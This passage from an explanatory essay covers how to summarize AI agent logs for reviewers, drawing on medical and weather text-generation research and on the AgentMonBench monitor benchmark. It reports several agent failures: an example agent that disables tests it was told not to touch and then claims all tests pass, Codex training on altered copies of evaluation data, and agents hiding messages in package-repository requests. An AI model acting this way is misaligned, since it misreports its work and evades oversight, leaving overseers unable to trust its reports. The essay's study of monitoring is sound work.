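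The third gap was the level of detail. BT-45's rules suited 45-minute periods, but they kept the same detail in reports on a whole week. A week contains 224 such periods, so a report with a paragraph for each is useless.

An agent that runs for many hours causes the same trouble. Suppose it performs the library upgrade in 40 projects, each with a log like the invented one. That makes 320 events, of which 120 score 80 or more. Under the high threshold, all 120 would have to go into the summary, which would exceed the length limit. Raising the threshold to 90 would still leave 40 sentences about disabled tests. A reader of a long report needs a new kind of event, "the agent disabled tests in all 40 projects", with a pointer to each case. A program therefore has to merge events again across all the projects before it scores them. Merging can hide exceptions, so if the agent also deleted a database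 in one project, the summary must still report that separately.

### Importance depends on the reader's decision

BabyTalk's developers planned separate texts about the same baby for doctors, nurses and parents. A doctor deciding on treatment needs to know about episodes of slow heartbeat and what may have caused them. A nurse starting a shift needs to know the baby's present condition, what colleagues have done and what care is due. Parents make few of these decisions and mostly want to know how their child is, in words that do not require medical training. A single importance score for each event would not work for all three readers, because an oxygen adjustment that matters to the nurse can mean nothing to the parents.

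The four install attempts in the upgrade log also show that an event's importance depends on the reader. If the attempts differed only in timing, the user who wanted a newer library doesn't need to read about them, but the administrator of the package server may care about nothing else. The test run at 10:40 scores only 40 in the table, but a developer trying to improve the agent would give it a high score because it shows what the agent knew when it gave up repairing three tests and disabled them.

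A program can ask who the reader is, but it may not be able to work out what that reader prefers. In another trial by Sun and colleagues, Codex had to choose a setting for a classifier, and the plan mentioned both accuracy and recall without ranking them. Codex chose accuracy without asking. That raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 but cut recall, the share of real cases that the classifier finds, from 1.00 to 0.33. This would be disastrous for someone screening for a disease but might be harmless for someone else. Which of these applied could not be determined from the log, so the user needed to see the choice. Codex explained it in its final message, after it had already delivered the configuration, whereas with the review tool attached it asked the user first.

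### AgentMonBench

To test whether a program selects well, researchers need to know what it should have selected. BT-45's developers could compare its output with experts' texts. For agents, Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, a benchmark in which a model acting as a monitor has to find decisions the user should check and point to the evidence for them. Its three subsets each contain 100 examples from software engineering.

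**SpecGAP** tests whether a monitor notices choices that the user never specified. Each example has a task document and the finished code. The researchers deleted 484 requirements, four or five from most of the documents, and left the code unchanged. The monitor has to find important behaviour in the code that the document no longer covers, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions. To build the answers, models traced each deleted requirement to the code in two independent ways, once requirement by requirement and once with the whole document in view. Human reviewers compared the two results and corrected them where necessary, keeping a model's version for only 66.5% of the requirements.

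**SilentSwap** leaves the document intact but makes five small changes to the code, each contradicting something in the document. For example, one change replaces exact matching of answers with matching by similar meaning, so the evaluation score no longer measures what the document describes. The project's existing tests must still pass. The researchers also had a model write a test to detect each change. They ran each test with no changes, with only its own change, with only the other four, and with all five. The test had to fail whenever its own change was present and pass otherwise, which shows that the five changes do not interfere with each other.

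FeedbackTrace is the only subset that uses activity logs. It comes from real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent did, for example by rejecting an approach or reporting a failure. The researchers cut off each log just before the objection. The monitor has to identify the decision the user objected to and cite one or two steps or paragraphs that prove it. The annotators could use the objection to find the decision, but not as evidence. A model drafted the answers and people revised them, changing the wording in all 100 cases and the evidence in 36.

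Two people independently reviewed the answers to each subset and agreed on between 92.4% and 93.6% of them. The answer key is therefore fairly reliable, but for FeedbackTrace it is also narrow, because it can include only decisions that users noticed and objected to. The researchers also dropped sessions with more than one qualifying decision, and the instructions tell the monitor that every log contains one, which a reviewer of ordinary runs cannot assume.

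User objections are still a promising substitute for the human summaries that agent logs lack. They accumulate without anyone having to summarize a run, and each one identifies something a reader would have wanted to know earlier.

### The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph

Sun and colleagues also propose the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, a way to prepare the material for a monitor. Ordinary code builds the graph without a language model, so the same log always gives the same graph.

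The program first splits the activity log into units of evidence. A paragraph of an agent's message is one unit, and a tool call with its result is another. Each unit keeps its original text, its position and an identifier. Using explicit signs in the log, such as identifiers and replies, the program then groups units into behaviours. A behaviour consists of what the user asked for, what the agent did about it and what the agent reported. The program groups behaviours by task and links the tasks to record which came first and which refer back to earlier ones. The monitor receives the tasks with their behaviours in order, along with a label for the current task.

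For code, a behaviour consists of a condition, an operation and a result. Links show when one function calls another or uses its output. The program ranks the files by their relation to the task document, the monitor picks some to read, and the program adds the pieces of code directly connected to them.

The graph resembles BT-45's set of linked events, but it has no importance scores and doesn't record which events caused others. It hardly narrows down the events in a log, so the monitor still has to choose among them, but it does put the request, the action and the report side by side. In the upgrade log, the instruction not to change the tests would appear next to the edit that disabled three of them and the message that all tests pass.

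Eight models tried the benchmark with and without the graph. Without it, they searched the code themselves or read the log in its original order. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure whether the monitor found and understood the right thing. Each score is the average of marks from two other language models.

| Monitor | SpecGAP: without → with graph | SilentSwap: without → with graph | FeedbackTrace: without → with graph |
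|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.268 → 0.288 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.583 → 0.603 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.223 → 0.268 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.125 → 0.155 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.135 → 0.160 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
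| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.690 → 0.730 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.678 → 0.710 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

Most of the gains from the graph are modest, and in some cases there were none. With the graph, Terra did slightly worse on real logs and Flash did slightly worse on omitted requirements, while Sol did equally well on silent changes with or without it. Scores from the two marking models conflicted on whether the graph had helped in 8 of 48 comparisons, so differences of a hundredth or two are weak evidence. All eight monitors ran with their reasoning switched off or set to low, and they might do better with more reasoning.

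The graph helped more consistently with finding the evidence. On the measures that simple rules can score, such as whether a monitor cited a correct step, every model improved on every subset. On FeedbackTrace, Sol cited at least one correct step in 61% of the logs with the graph and 55% without it. Models did worse on longer logs. When they read the log in its original order, the share of logs in which they cited a correct step, averaged over three of the models, fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest third. The graph raised the share in the longest third by about 11 points. The longer logs may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop.

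The researchers tested three models again on FeedbackTrace after removing either the grouping into behaviours or the larger structure of tasks and links. In five of the six cases, the monitor cited worse evidence than the same model had cited from the plain log.

A good selector must also report nothing when there is nothing to disclose, which BT-45 could not do well. Sun and colleagues tested this separately for three models, using 50 examples per subset with something to disclose and 50 without. On real logs, GLM-5.3 with the graph caught 54% of the decisions and raised false alarms on 16% of the runs with nothing to disclose. Without the graph, it caught 46% and raised false alarms on 36%. Luna with the graph caught 94% but raised false alarms on 84%.

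These rates look worse when problems are uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain a decision worth checking. GLM-5.3 would raise 54 correct alarms and 144 false ones. Luna would raise 94 correct alarms and 756 false ones, so a reviewer who checked them all would still open 850 of the 1,000 logs.

### Problems that nobody listed

Any fixed rule for importance is based on the problems its writers thought of, so it would have missed the messages that OpenAI's agents hid in requests to a package repository. In another of the Codex trials, the agent tried adding 80 extra training examples to a classifier, and accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75%. Eight of the 80 were altered copies of the data used to measure accuracy, so the higher score was not reliable evidence of an improvement. A rule that scores events by type would rate this step as routine, because adding training data is routine.

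BT-45's detector for abrupt changes partly solved the problem of unforeseen events, because it could flag a change without identifying its type. A program can run similar general checks on agent logs. It can flag a command the agent has never used before, a drop in the number of tests run, or a change to a file outside the project. Checking the number of tests would have exposed the skipped tests in the upgrade log even if the program had scored the edit wrongly.

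General checks also flag many harmless events, so the summary has to let the reader decide whether an event is a problem. It can report the unusual fact without calling it a problem and attach an evidence link to the steps behind the statement. "The agent added 80 training examples from a new source" would be enough to prompt a data scientist to open the file. In the trial without the review tool, Codex noted that the training set had grown from 200 to 280 examples but did not mention where some of the new ones came from.

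However, a reviewer can see the relevant evidence and still judge it wrongly. Sun and colleagues traced the failures of three monitors that used the graph and found that most occurred after the monitor had received the relevant evidence. On FeedbackTrace, all of the failures did, and there were 55 to 66 per 100 logs, depending on the monitor and the marking model. A human expert may do better than these models with the same steps on the screen, but a hurried one may not open the link at all. The five Codex trials are encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers chose known problems and ran each case only once with the review tool and once without. The tool also gave Codex checklists of what to look for, so the organized evidence alone may not explain the results.

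Another limit of evidence links is that they lead only to the steps behind events the summary mentions. If the selector drops the odd requests to the package repository, the reader has no link to follow. One remedy is to reserve a few lines of every summary for the run's most unusual events, whatever their importance scores. In a quiet run, those lines would often waste a few seconds of the reader's time on something harmless.

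## Describing time, cause and sequence

A program that has chosen the right events can still mislead readers when it puts them into sentences. Tenses and time phrases indicate when an event happened, and two sentences side by side can suggest that one event led to the other. BT-45 had trouble with both. *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* lists weak reporting of time and weak narratives among the ways its texts fell short of the experts'. In *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, Reiter, Gatt and colleagues examine these problems in individual texts. Their most frequent example is a deliberately chosen poor text about a baby's condition from 13:30 to 14:10.

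### Start times and success times

One BT-45 text contained the words "After 6 attempts, at 14:17". The program had given the start time of the whole group of attempts, but readers took it for the time when staff succeeded, which was 14:35.

The same rule does no harm when every attempt fails. In the 13:30 case, staff tried three times to put a line into one of the baby's veins, first at 13:53 and last at 14:08. BT-45 reported three failed attempts "at 13:53", which Reiter and colleagues consider reasonable. But if the last attempt had worked, BT-45 would have written that "at 13.53 a peripheral venous line was inserted successfully", which is 15 minutes too early. A doctor might assume that the baby had been receiving fluids through the line since 13:53.

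The linguists Marc Moens and Mark Steedman offered an explanation in 1988 by dividing an event into a preparation, a culmination and a resulting state. "Inserted successfully at" refers to the culmination, so readers attach the time to the moment the line went in. A failed attempt has no culmination, so readers attach the time to the attempt itself. BabyTalk's developers began adding a catalogue of event types based on this work, separate from their medical catalogue.

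For agent logs, recording only when an event starts and ends may not be enough. Suppose an agent starts moving a company to a new database at 9:00, switches the users over at 9:40 and deletes temporary files until 10:30. Someone investigating a fault that occurred at 10:00 needs to know when the users were switched over, and a program will have that time only if it stores the event's culmination separately from its start and end.

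### Event time and reference time

Tense also depends on a reference time, which the reader has to work out. In 1947 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished this time, the point from which the speaker views the event, from the time of speaking and the time of the event.

| Tense | Order of the three times | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple past | Event and reference together, before speaking | The agent disabled three tests at 10:52. |
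| Past perfect | Event before reference, both before speaking | By 10:55 the agent had disabled three tests. |
| Present perfect | Event before reference, which is the time of speaking | The agent has disabled three tests. |

The present perfect suggests that the tests are still off. The simple past leaves open whether the agent switched them on again later.

When an account follows time order, each event in the simple past moves the reference time forward, and the reader rarely has to think about it. BT-45 often broke time order because it built its paragraphs around key events, and some of the linked events had happened earlier. It marked these steps back with the past perfect. In the 13:30 case, its last paragraph starts with the failed attempts at 13:53 and moves through several changes in blood oxygen. It then uses the past perfect to report, in reverse order, a spike in the baby's chest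 temperature (about 14:04), a reduction in the oxygen supply (14:03) and an examination (13:50). The paragraph gives no clock time except 13:53, so a reader can't tell that staff examined the baby before the first attempt to insert the line and reduced the oxygen after it.

A summary can still help a reader in a hurry by opening with the most important fact. It can then tell the rest in time order, giving a clock time wherever it has to go back to an earlier event.

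### Values that do not follow from each other

BT-45 reported that the baby's blood oxygen "suddenly decreased to 8.1" and, two sentences later in the same paragraph, that it "suddenly decreased to 9.3". Medical staff in the trial complained that a value cannot decrease from 8.1 to 9.3. The reading had risen to 19 between the two falls, and the text made no sense without that rise. BT-45 had scored the falls as important and the rise as unimportant, partly because it correctly classified the 19 as a sensor fault.

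Reiter and colleagues call this a continuity problem, after the film-making mistake of showing a glass full in one shot and empty in the next. The human-written text for the same baby also has a continuity problem, since the toe temperature falls to 35.4 and later "falls" to 35.7, but nobody complained about it. The researchers suggest that readers may notice a contradiction only when the two statements are close together, both in the text and in time.

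Summaries of agent logs can cause the same confusion. Suppose 214 tests pass, then a network outage makes half of them fail, and then 212 pass. A program that omits the outage as an artefact might write that the number of passing tests "rose to 214" and then "rose to 212". To prevent this, it can compare each new value with the last one it mentioned for that quantity. If the verb doesn't fit, the program can mention the outage or write "212, two fewer than before".

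Readers also have trouble when a program separates values that belong together. Doctors look at a baby's chest and toe temperatures as a pair. In one case an expert wrote, "He is warm centrally but T2 drifts down over the 45 minutes", where T2 is the toe temperature. BT-45 gave both starting values but described the toe's decline in a new paragraph. Across the trial's 24 cases, 18 of BT-45's paragraphs mentioned only one of the two temperatures, compared with three in the human texts. When the right decision was to manage the baby's temperature, staff scored 0.33 with BT-45's texts and 0.55 with the experts'. The wording may not explain the whole gap, because BT-45 was also bad at detecting changes that took minutes rather than seconds.

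In a test report, the numbers of tests that passed, failed and did not run belong together. If the report says only that 215 tests passed, readers may assume that all of them did, even if there were 218.

### What forecasters mean by "evening"

SumTime's developers studied time phrases closely because crews on oil rigs plan their work around forecasts. Reiter and Sripada, in *Learning the Meaning and Usage of Time Phrases*, collected 1,119 forecasts by five meteorologists, along with the simulated weather data the meteorologists had used. A program split the wind statements into phrases and searched the data for the entry that matched each phrase. For example, one forecast had the wind turning north-northwest at 24 to 28 knots "late evening". The data, which gave values every three hours, showed such a wind only at midnight, so the forecaster meant midnight.

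The method produced 2,539 matches. The researchers checked it on phrases with an obvious meaning, such as "by midnight", and it found the expected time in 86% of cases.

The five forecasters used "by midday" in much the same way but disagreed about "by evening". One forecaster meant midnight in 80 of 91 uses, while another meant 18:00 in 27 of 34. A third meant midnight 14 times, 18:00 13 times and 21:00 11 times. Matching errors are unlikely to explain differences this large, since the researchers used the same matching method for all five.

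Readers also disagree about what time phrases mean. Reiter reports in *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, a blog post for the text-generation software company Arria, that some people took "by evening" to mean 18:00, others 21:00 and others midnight, while nearly everyone agreed on "by midnight". If a forecaster writes "by evening" because they expect strong winds at 18:00, a crew who take it to mean midnight might plan to unload a supply boat at 21:00.

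SumTime could avoid the ambiguous phrases and use the others consistently. Its developers tested whether readers liked the result by asking more than 70 regular users of marine forecasts to compare pairs of texts. Some pairs set a forecaster's text against SumTime's. Others set it against a hybrid, in which SumTime's wording expressed the content that the forecaster had chosen. Reiter, in *NLG Evaluation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the results:

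| Question | Preferred computer wording | Preferred human text | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime: more appropriate? | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| SumTime: more accurate? | 51% | 33% | 15% |
| SumTime: easier to read? | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| Hybrid: more appropriate? | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| Hybrid: more accurate? | 45% | 36% | 19% |
| Hybrid: easier to read? | 51% | 17% | 33% |

The last row is the best evidence for careful wording, because the two texts had the same content and the result is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). SumTime's full texts had no clear advantage in readability, so its choice of content may have cancelled some of the benefit of its wording. Reiter treats only two of the six results as significant, the hybrid's readability and the appropriateness of SumTime's texts, because those were the hypotheses the researchers had set in advance. The study measured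 which texts people preferred, not how well they used the forecasts. In the BT-45 trial, staff preferred graphs but made better decisions with the human texts.

An agent's log usually has exact times, so a summary can print "18:00". Weather forecasters have a reason to be vague about times because they are predicting when the wind will change, but a summarizer has no such reason. Words for outcomes are a bigger problem. Reiter and Sripada (2002), in *Human Variation and Lexical Choice*, asked 21 students and staff at the University of Aberdeen which of five people "knows Java", a programming language. Everyone excluded the person who had only heard of it and included the one who could write complex programs. Three of the 21 accepted someone who could make very simple changes to an existing program, five accepted someone who could build a very simple one with a special tool, and 13 accepted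 someone who could write programs of limited structure. The meanings of "fixed", "tested" and "finished" probably vary as much among readers of agent summaries.

For people who will read only one text, Reiter and Sripada recommend words that everyone understands the same way. Regular readers can learn a richer vocabulary if the program always uses each word with the same meaning. If a word might still be misunderstood, a little redundancy helps. In "the thin red book", for example, "thin" helps identify the book for a listener who may not agree about what counts as red. In a summary of an agent's work, "The agent fixed the login error, and the login test now passes" lets the reader check what "fixed" means.

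Using synonyms for variety can also mislead readers. Some forecasters used "decreasing" for a larger drop in wind than "easing", while others used only one of the two words. If a summary uses "fixed" for one bug, "resolved" for another and "addressed" for a third, a careful reader may look for a difference that doesn't exist.

### What the nurses' texts had

Two discourse analysts, Andy McKinlay and Chris McVittie, compared some of BT-45's texts with the human ones and found the human texts much better as narratives. They used the linguist William Labov's definition, in which a narrative of real events also contains material that helps the listener make sense of them, such as an opening summary, evaluations and explanations. Their main criticism was that BT-45 did not link related events into a whole. Its texts also had no conclusion. BT-45's text for the 13:30 case ends with the examination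 at 13:50, while the human text ends with the baby's oxygen, heart rate, blood pressure and temperatures at 14:10.

Sambaraju, Reiter and colleagues (2011), in *What is in a text and what does it do*, applied the same kind of analysis to BT-Nurse, the BabyTalk system that wrote reports for nurses at the end of a 12-hour shift. They compared an early version's account of one baby's breathing with an expert nurse's. The nurse's account began with the baby breathing ordinary air and ended with the baby taking spontaneous breaths. BT-Nurse's account began with a fall in oxygen saturation, put an event from 14:30 before one from 12:15, and ended with a drug. Sambaraju and colleagues conclude that the first item serves to introduce the subject and the last to tell the reader how things turned out. They analysed only one pair of texts in this way, but a nurse who used the system on the ward similarly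 complained that a summary did not convey "the feeling that the baby has made progress".

A summary for someone deciding whether to accept a piece of software should usually follow the software, as a summary of neonatal care follows the baby. If it follows the agent's actions instead, it naturally ends when the agent stops and can leave out the condition of the code. An incident investigator, however, may need an account that follows the agent across several systems.

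Reiter and colleagues diagnosed the narrative problem by reading texts. They did not test narrative on its own by giving doctors the same events with and without a good narrative. They did find that BT-45 texts with more of the experts' content did not reliably come closer to the experts' texts in how well they supported decisions. This fits the idea that choosing the right events is not enough, but it doesn't show that the missing element was narrative.

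### Causes that nobody recorded

Readers assume that a writer has put two facts together for a reason, so they often infer a cause that the text doesn't state. Most people who read "The agent edited the parser. Two tests passed" will credit the edit, and most who read "Two tests failed. The agent had edited the parser" will blame it.

Sambaraju and colleagues found that nurses relied on this habit. When a nurse wrote "On ventilation, oxygen requirement reduced to 30%", the opening words presented the improvement as a consequence of the ventilation. BT-Nurse sometimes made related events look coincidental by giving each one a similar approximate time. It did this when it reported that staff had put in a breathing tube, given morphine and given suxamethonium, a muscle relaxant. The drugs were part of the procedure, and the nurse had put them in brackets after it.

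BT-45 and BT-Nurse produced texts with too few links between events. A language model can easily add too many, because phrases like "so", "which fixed" and "after realizing" make its prose flow whether or not the log supports them. Adding motives is especially risky, since a reader may excuse an action that seems to have had a good reason. The BabyTalk studies did not measure this risk, which follows from how people read, but they suggest that a text can help without such additions. In the BT-45 trial, staff made their best decisions with summaries written by experts who were told to leave out explicit medical interpretation.

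### Two accounts of the library upgrade

The invented log of the library upgrade could produce this smooth paragraph:

> The agent installed the new version of the library at 10:05, after four attempts. It then edited the code, which fixed two of the six failing tests. Three of the remaining tests didn't suit the new version, so the agent disabled them. Another edit fixed the last one, and the final test run had no failures.

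All the actions and figures come from the log, but the paragraph is badly misleading. The installation succeeded at 10:19. The upgrade itself may have fixed the two tests. Nothing in the log shows that the three tests were out of date, and this invented reason turns a breach of the user's instructions into sensible maintenance. The further edit came before the agent disabled the tests, so the agent did not save the hardest repair for last, as the paragraph suggests. A more careful version would read:

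> The agent upgraded the library but also disabled three tests, which the user had asked it not to change. Installation began at 10:05 and succeeded at 10:19, on the fourth attempt. The number of failing tests fell from six at 10:02 to four at 10:40. The upgrade or a code edit at 10:31 may explain this. The agent edited the code again at 10:48. At 10:52 it disabled three of the four failing tests and recorded no reason. In the last run, at 10:55, those three did not run and the other 215 passed. The second edit probably fixed the fourth test. At 11:10 the agent reported that all tests pass, but the three tests are still disabled and failed the last time they ran.

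The differences suggest some rules for writers and for programs:

- If something took several attempts, give the time of the first attempt and the time of the success. If it never succeeded, give the time of the last attempt.
- After the opening sentence, keep to time order.
- Give both the old and the new value when a figure changes, and keep figures that add up to a total in one sentence.
- End with the state of the work, including anything the agent left disabled or unfinished.
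- Write "because" only when the log itself connects two events. Write "probably" when the evidence favours one cause but does not prove it. When several causes are possible, name them, since "after" alone will make readers pick the nearest.
- Report a motive only if the agent stated one, and attribute it to the agent.

The careful version is more than twice as long as the smooth one, which matters when a reviewer has 50 runs to read. The first sentence of the careful version is enough for a reader who only needs to decide whether to open the log. A program that has to shorten the careful version should leave out both the drop from six failures to four and its possible causes, because a shorter sentence about them would probably imply that the edit caused the drop.

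## Writing the summary with rules, neural networks and language models

The careful account of the library upgrade contains about a dozen facts. A program can put such facts into words by filling in sentence templates that a developer wrote, by running a neural network trained on pairs of records and human-written texts, or by prompting a general language model. All three methods can produce readable English, but they differ in how far they guarantee that the text matches the record.

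### Templates and rules

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "In the last test run, {passed} tests passed and {skipped} did not run". A program fills the gaps with numbers from the test report, so if the report contains 215 and 3, the sentence can't contain any others. When Puduppully and colleagues compared systems on the RotoWire basketball data, they treated the template texts as the gold standard for the accuracy of stated facts.

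The guarantee is only that the text matches the event table, so a bad sensor reading in the table still reaches the reader, as BT-45's oxygen saturation of 0 probably did. Rules can also be wrong, like the one behind "at 14:17", but a faulty rule produces the same error every time, so a developer who finds the error can remove it from all future texts.

The main drawback of templates is the labour, since someone has to write one for every type of event. An agent with a command line will soon do something that no template covers. The program can then quote the command, which is accurate but may not be very informative. Language models can reduce the labour by helping to build the rules, as in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025). Developers can then inspect the rules before any reader depends on them.

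### Why trained networks invented facts

An end-to-end neural network turns data into text without separate stages. Training uses a table paired with a human-written text and adjusts the network's parameters to make the words of that text more likely. It doesn't mark which of those words came from the table.

The journalists who wrote RotoWire's game reports mentioned injuries, winning streaks and the next opponent, none of which appear in the statistics tables paired with the reports. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (Wang, 2020) found that only about 60% of the reports' content could be traced to the tables. A neural network trained on these tables and reports learns that a report usually ends with a sentence about the next game, so it writes a similar sentence for a new game. Because its input doesn't include the schedule, it fills in a plausible team.

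Other datasets had the same flaw. In WikiBio, which pairs tables with short biographies, 62% of the human-written biographies mention something not in the table, according to *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019). One remedy was to supply the missing data, which is why a later basketball dataset on Hugging Face includes fields about the next game.

Cleaner training texts reduced the problem but did not remove it. *ToTTo* (2020) describes a dataset whose texts match their tables, and networks trained on it still added unsupported words such as "first" and "winning". Networks also misstated facts that were in their input. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives an example in which the table lists 18 wins and 5 losses for the Houston Rockets and the text has "18-4". In a set of slides, Reiter (2023) reports that making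 a network follow an explicit plan greatly reduced wrong names and numbers in basketball texts and somewhat reduced wrong words, but did not reduce statements that were misleading in context.

A team could easily repeat the RotoWire mistake with agent logs by training a network on the agents' final messages, which are readily available because every run has one. If many of those messages claim that all tests pass when the log does not show it, the network will learn to end its summaries with the same unsupported claim.

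### How often language models get the data wrong

A general language model needs only an instruction and the data, not paired examples. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) tested this approach on newly collected data so that the models could not have seen it during training. The models wrote weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice hockey reports, captions for health statistics and descriptions of people, places and other entities, with 100 test records for each task. Kasner and Dušek prompted them to use only facts that could be derived from the data.

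Crowdworkers found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the texts by three open models of the time, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, each with 7 billion parameters. These models averaged 2.6 to 3.9 errors per text. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 made errors in 61% of its texts, averaging 1.4 per text. The kind of error depended on the data. When given a short list of facts about an entity, the models seldom contradicted those facts but added about one unsupported statement per text. Weather forecasts, which drew on long tables of readings, had more than eight errors each.

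Kasner and Dušek also found problems relevant to log summaries. The models guessed units when the data did not include them. They also put identifiers, timestamps and other technical details into the text, so the researchers removed the irrelevant fields by hand. When the researchers gave the models a sample text without its underlying data, the models copied names from the sample. Developers who include a sample summary in a prompt should check the output for names copied from it.

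Newer models make far fewer errors. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, repeated the test with GPT-4.1, which averaged from 0.12 errors per text for entities to 1.05 for phones, with 0.76 for weather forecasts. The open model Qwen3-32B ranged from 0.45 to 2.53. GPT-5.1 counted these errors, so the figures are only roughly comparable with the crowdworkers' counts. However, the automatic judge in the 2024 study found more errors than people did, so the switch to automatic counting probably does not explain the drop.

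Song and colleagues also trained a very small model (1.7 billion parameters) on texts written by a larger model. They first cut some of the records into smaller pieces, which made them easier for the larger model to describe. The small model made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 on every input except weather, where it made 4.47 per text. A company whose agents all produce logs in one format might be able to train a cheap summarizer this way, but the weather result suggests it could make many errors, because the long series of weather readings are the closest of the five inputs to a log.

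Large models now rarely make errors on very short inputs. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, gave models one to nine facts to put into sentences in four languages. According to an automatic judge, two open models with over 100 billion parameters added unsupported information in 0.6% to 0.7% of their outputs and left out a fact in 0.3% to 0.5%. The smallest models added unsupported information in 3.6% to 12.8% of their outputs and left out a fact in 7.1% to 9.7%.

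The researchers had deliberately made some of the facts false to see whether models would "correct" them. The effect averaged only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. But when the data placed the Battle of White Mountain in 2013, the model Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620, despite an instruction to keep all values exactly as given. A summarizer that did this would be most likely to alter the strangest facts in a log, which are often the ones a reviewer needs.

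### The form of the input

*Input Matters* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2025) comes closer to the problem of agent logs. Two models summarized 30 professional basketball games from complete play-by-play records, with more than 450 plays per game. The records came in three formats: the original descriptions in ordinary language, a table with a row for each play, and JSON, a structured text format that labels every value and can group related ones. The researchers then marked all the errors in the summaries by hand.

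| Format of the record | Errors per 100 words, Llama 3.1 70B | Errors per 100 words, Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 2.17 | 2.14 |
| Table | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| Original descriptions | 7.05 | 6.04 |

The summaries averaged 408 words for Llama and 505 for Qwen, so even the best format left roughly 9 to 11 errors per summary. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer errors. The difference between formats is more likely to persist. The JSON record had 70,000 to 80,000 tokens and the original descriptions only 13,000, yet the longer input led to far fewer errors. Each JSON entry listed the player, the action, the outcome and the running score separately, so the model had less to infer. Typical errors were calling a turnover a rebound, or writing that a team had tied the game when it had not.

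Repairing the input had a similar effect in earlier work that Sundararajan reviews in *The 1st Workshop for Young Researchers in Natural Language Generation* (2025). Many ToTTo tables had faults, such as several values in one cell or missing information. After Sundararajan corrected the tables, errors fell by 62% and 57% in two sizes of T5, an older neural model, and by 52% and 76% in two sizes of Llama 2. A large share of what the models seemed to invent therefore came from faults in the data.

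For agent logs, this supports completing the first two stages before any model writes a summary. An entry such as "test run; 215 passed; 0 failed; 3 skipped; previous run: 214 passed, 4 failed" is longer than a raw line of output, but the model doesn't have to find the earlier run and compare the two.

### Should the model do the analysis?

Reiter makes a more general case for keeping analysis out of the model. In January 2023, Reiter gave ChatGPT made-up figures for wind, rain and temperature. The description was mostly correct but ended by saying it appeared to be a sunny day, although the data contained nothing about sun or cloud. Reiter (2023), in *LLMs and Data-to-text*, concludes from this and from conversations with other developers that language models are very good at the last stage, choosing words and forming sentences, but less good at planning a document and poor at finding patterns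 in data. Reiter recommends using a separate program to find the important facts, a plan to put them in order, and a language model only to phrase them. The textbook *Natural Language Generation* adds that many neural models are bad at removing noise from sensor data and may need a separate program for that too.

This arrangement has advantages however good the model is. A developer can test a program that counts skipped tests, and the program gives the same answer every time.

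But Reiter was writing about the models of 2023. Today's models can analyse a long log directly, and they can also write and run a short program to count the skipped tests. The model then chooses what to count, but ordinary code does the counting, and a reviewer can rerun it. Reiter's division between analysis and phrasing then matters less than whether a person can check the analysis.

The strongest objection to hand-built stages is that they find only what their developers anticipated. A model that reads the whole log may detect something odd, such as the messages that OpenAI's agents left in a package repository. Anthropic's monitoring system, described below, flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives even though its list of harms did not explicitly cover such attempts.

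Osuji, Timoney and colleagues (2025) directly tested dividing up the work in *Are Multi-Agents the new Pipeline Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems?* and found no benefit. They gave separate copies of GPT-4.1 the jobs of ordering the facts, grouping them into sentences and writing the text. Further copies checked each result and could send it back, with at most three attempts per job, and another copy coordinated the process. They compared this staged system with GPT-4.1 given a single prompt with five examples. Three of the researchers rated 100 texts from each system without knowing which system wrote them. On a scale of 1 to 7, the staged system scored 6.98 for leaving nothing out and 6.97 for adding nothing, while the single prompt scored 6.97 and 6.98.

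The scores were so close to the maximum that no method could have shown much improvement. The rated texts covered only two to seven facts, and GPT-4.1 may have seen the dataset during training. The experiment also supplied the facts in advance, so it did not test the stages that Reiter most wants to keep out of the model.

*RAG as a collapsed NLG pipeline* (Sivaprasad, Sundararajan and Howcroft, 2026) uses the classic stages to trace failures in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to a language model. The search amounts to content selection, so if it misses the step in which an agent disabled three tests, the summary will leave that step out however good the language model's instructions are.

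### From execution traces to explanations

The most detailed test of a staged system on agent logs comes from Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*. Their system writes explanations for people who use agents but do not build them. It works in six steps:

1. A program converts the log to a standard format that keeps what the agent wrote apart from what its tools returned.
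2. A language model breaks the user's goal into small requirements that can each be checked separately.
3. For every step of the log, the model proposes which requirements the agent now treats as settled and what evidence there is for them. Each proposal must point to a place in the log.
4. Fixed rules discard proposals that point to the wrong kind of entry or to nothing.
5. Fixed rules compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence and give each requirement a label. The result is a structured report on the whole run.
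6. A language model turns the report into a narrative and may not add anything else.

The labels depend on three yes-or-no questions. Evidence from the agent's own words, such as its comments or tool inputs, counts separately from evidence the tools returned.

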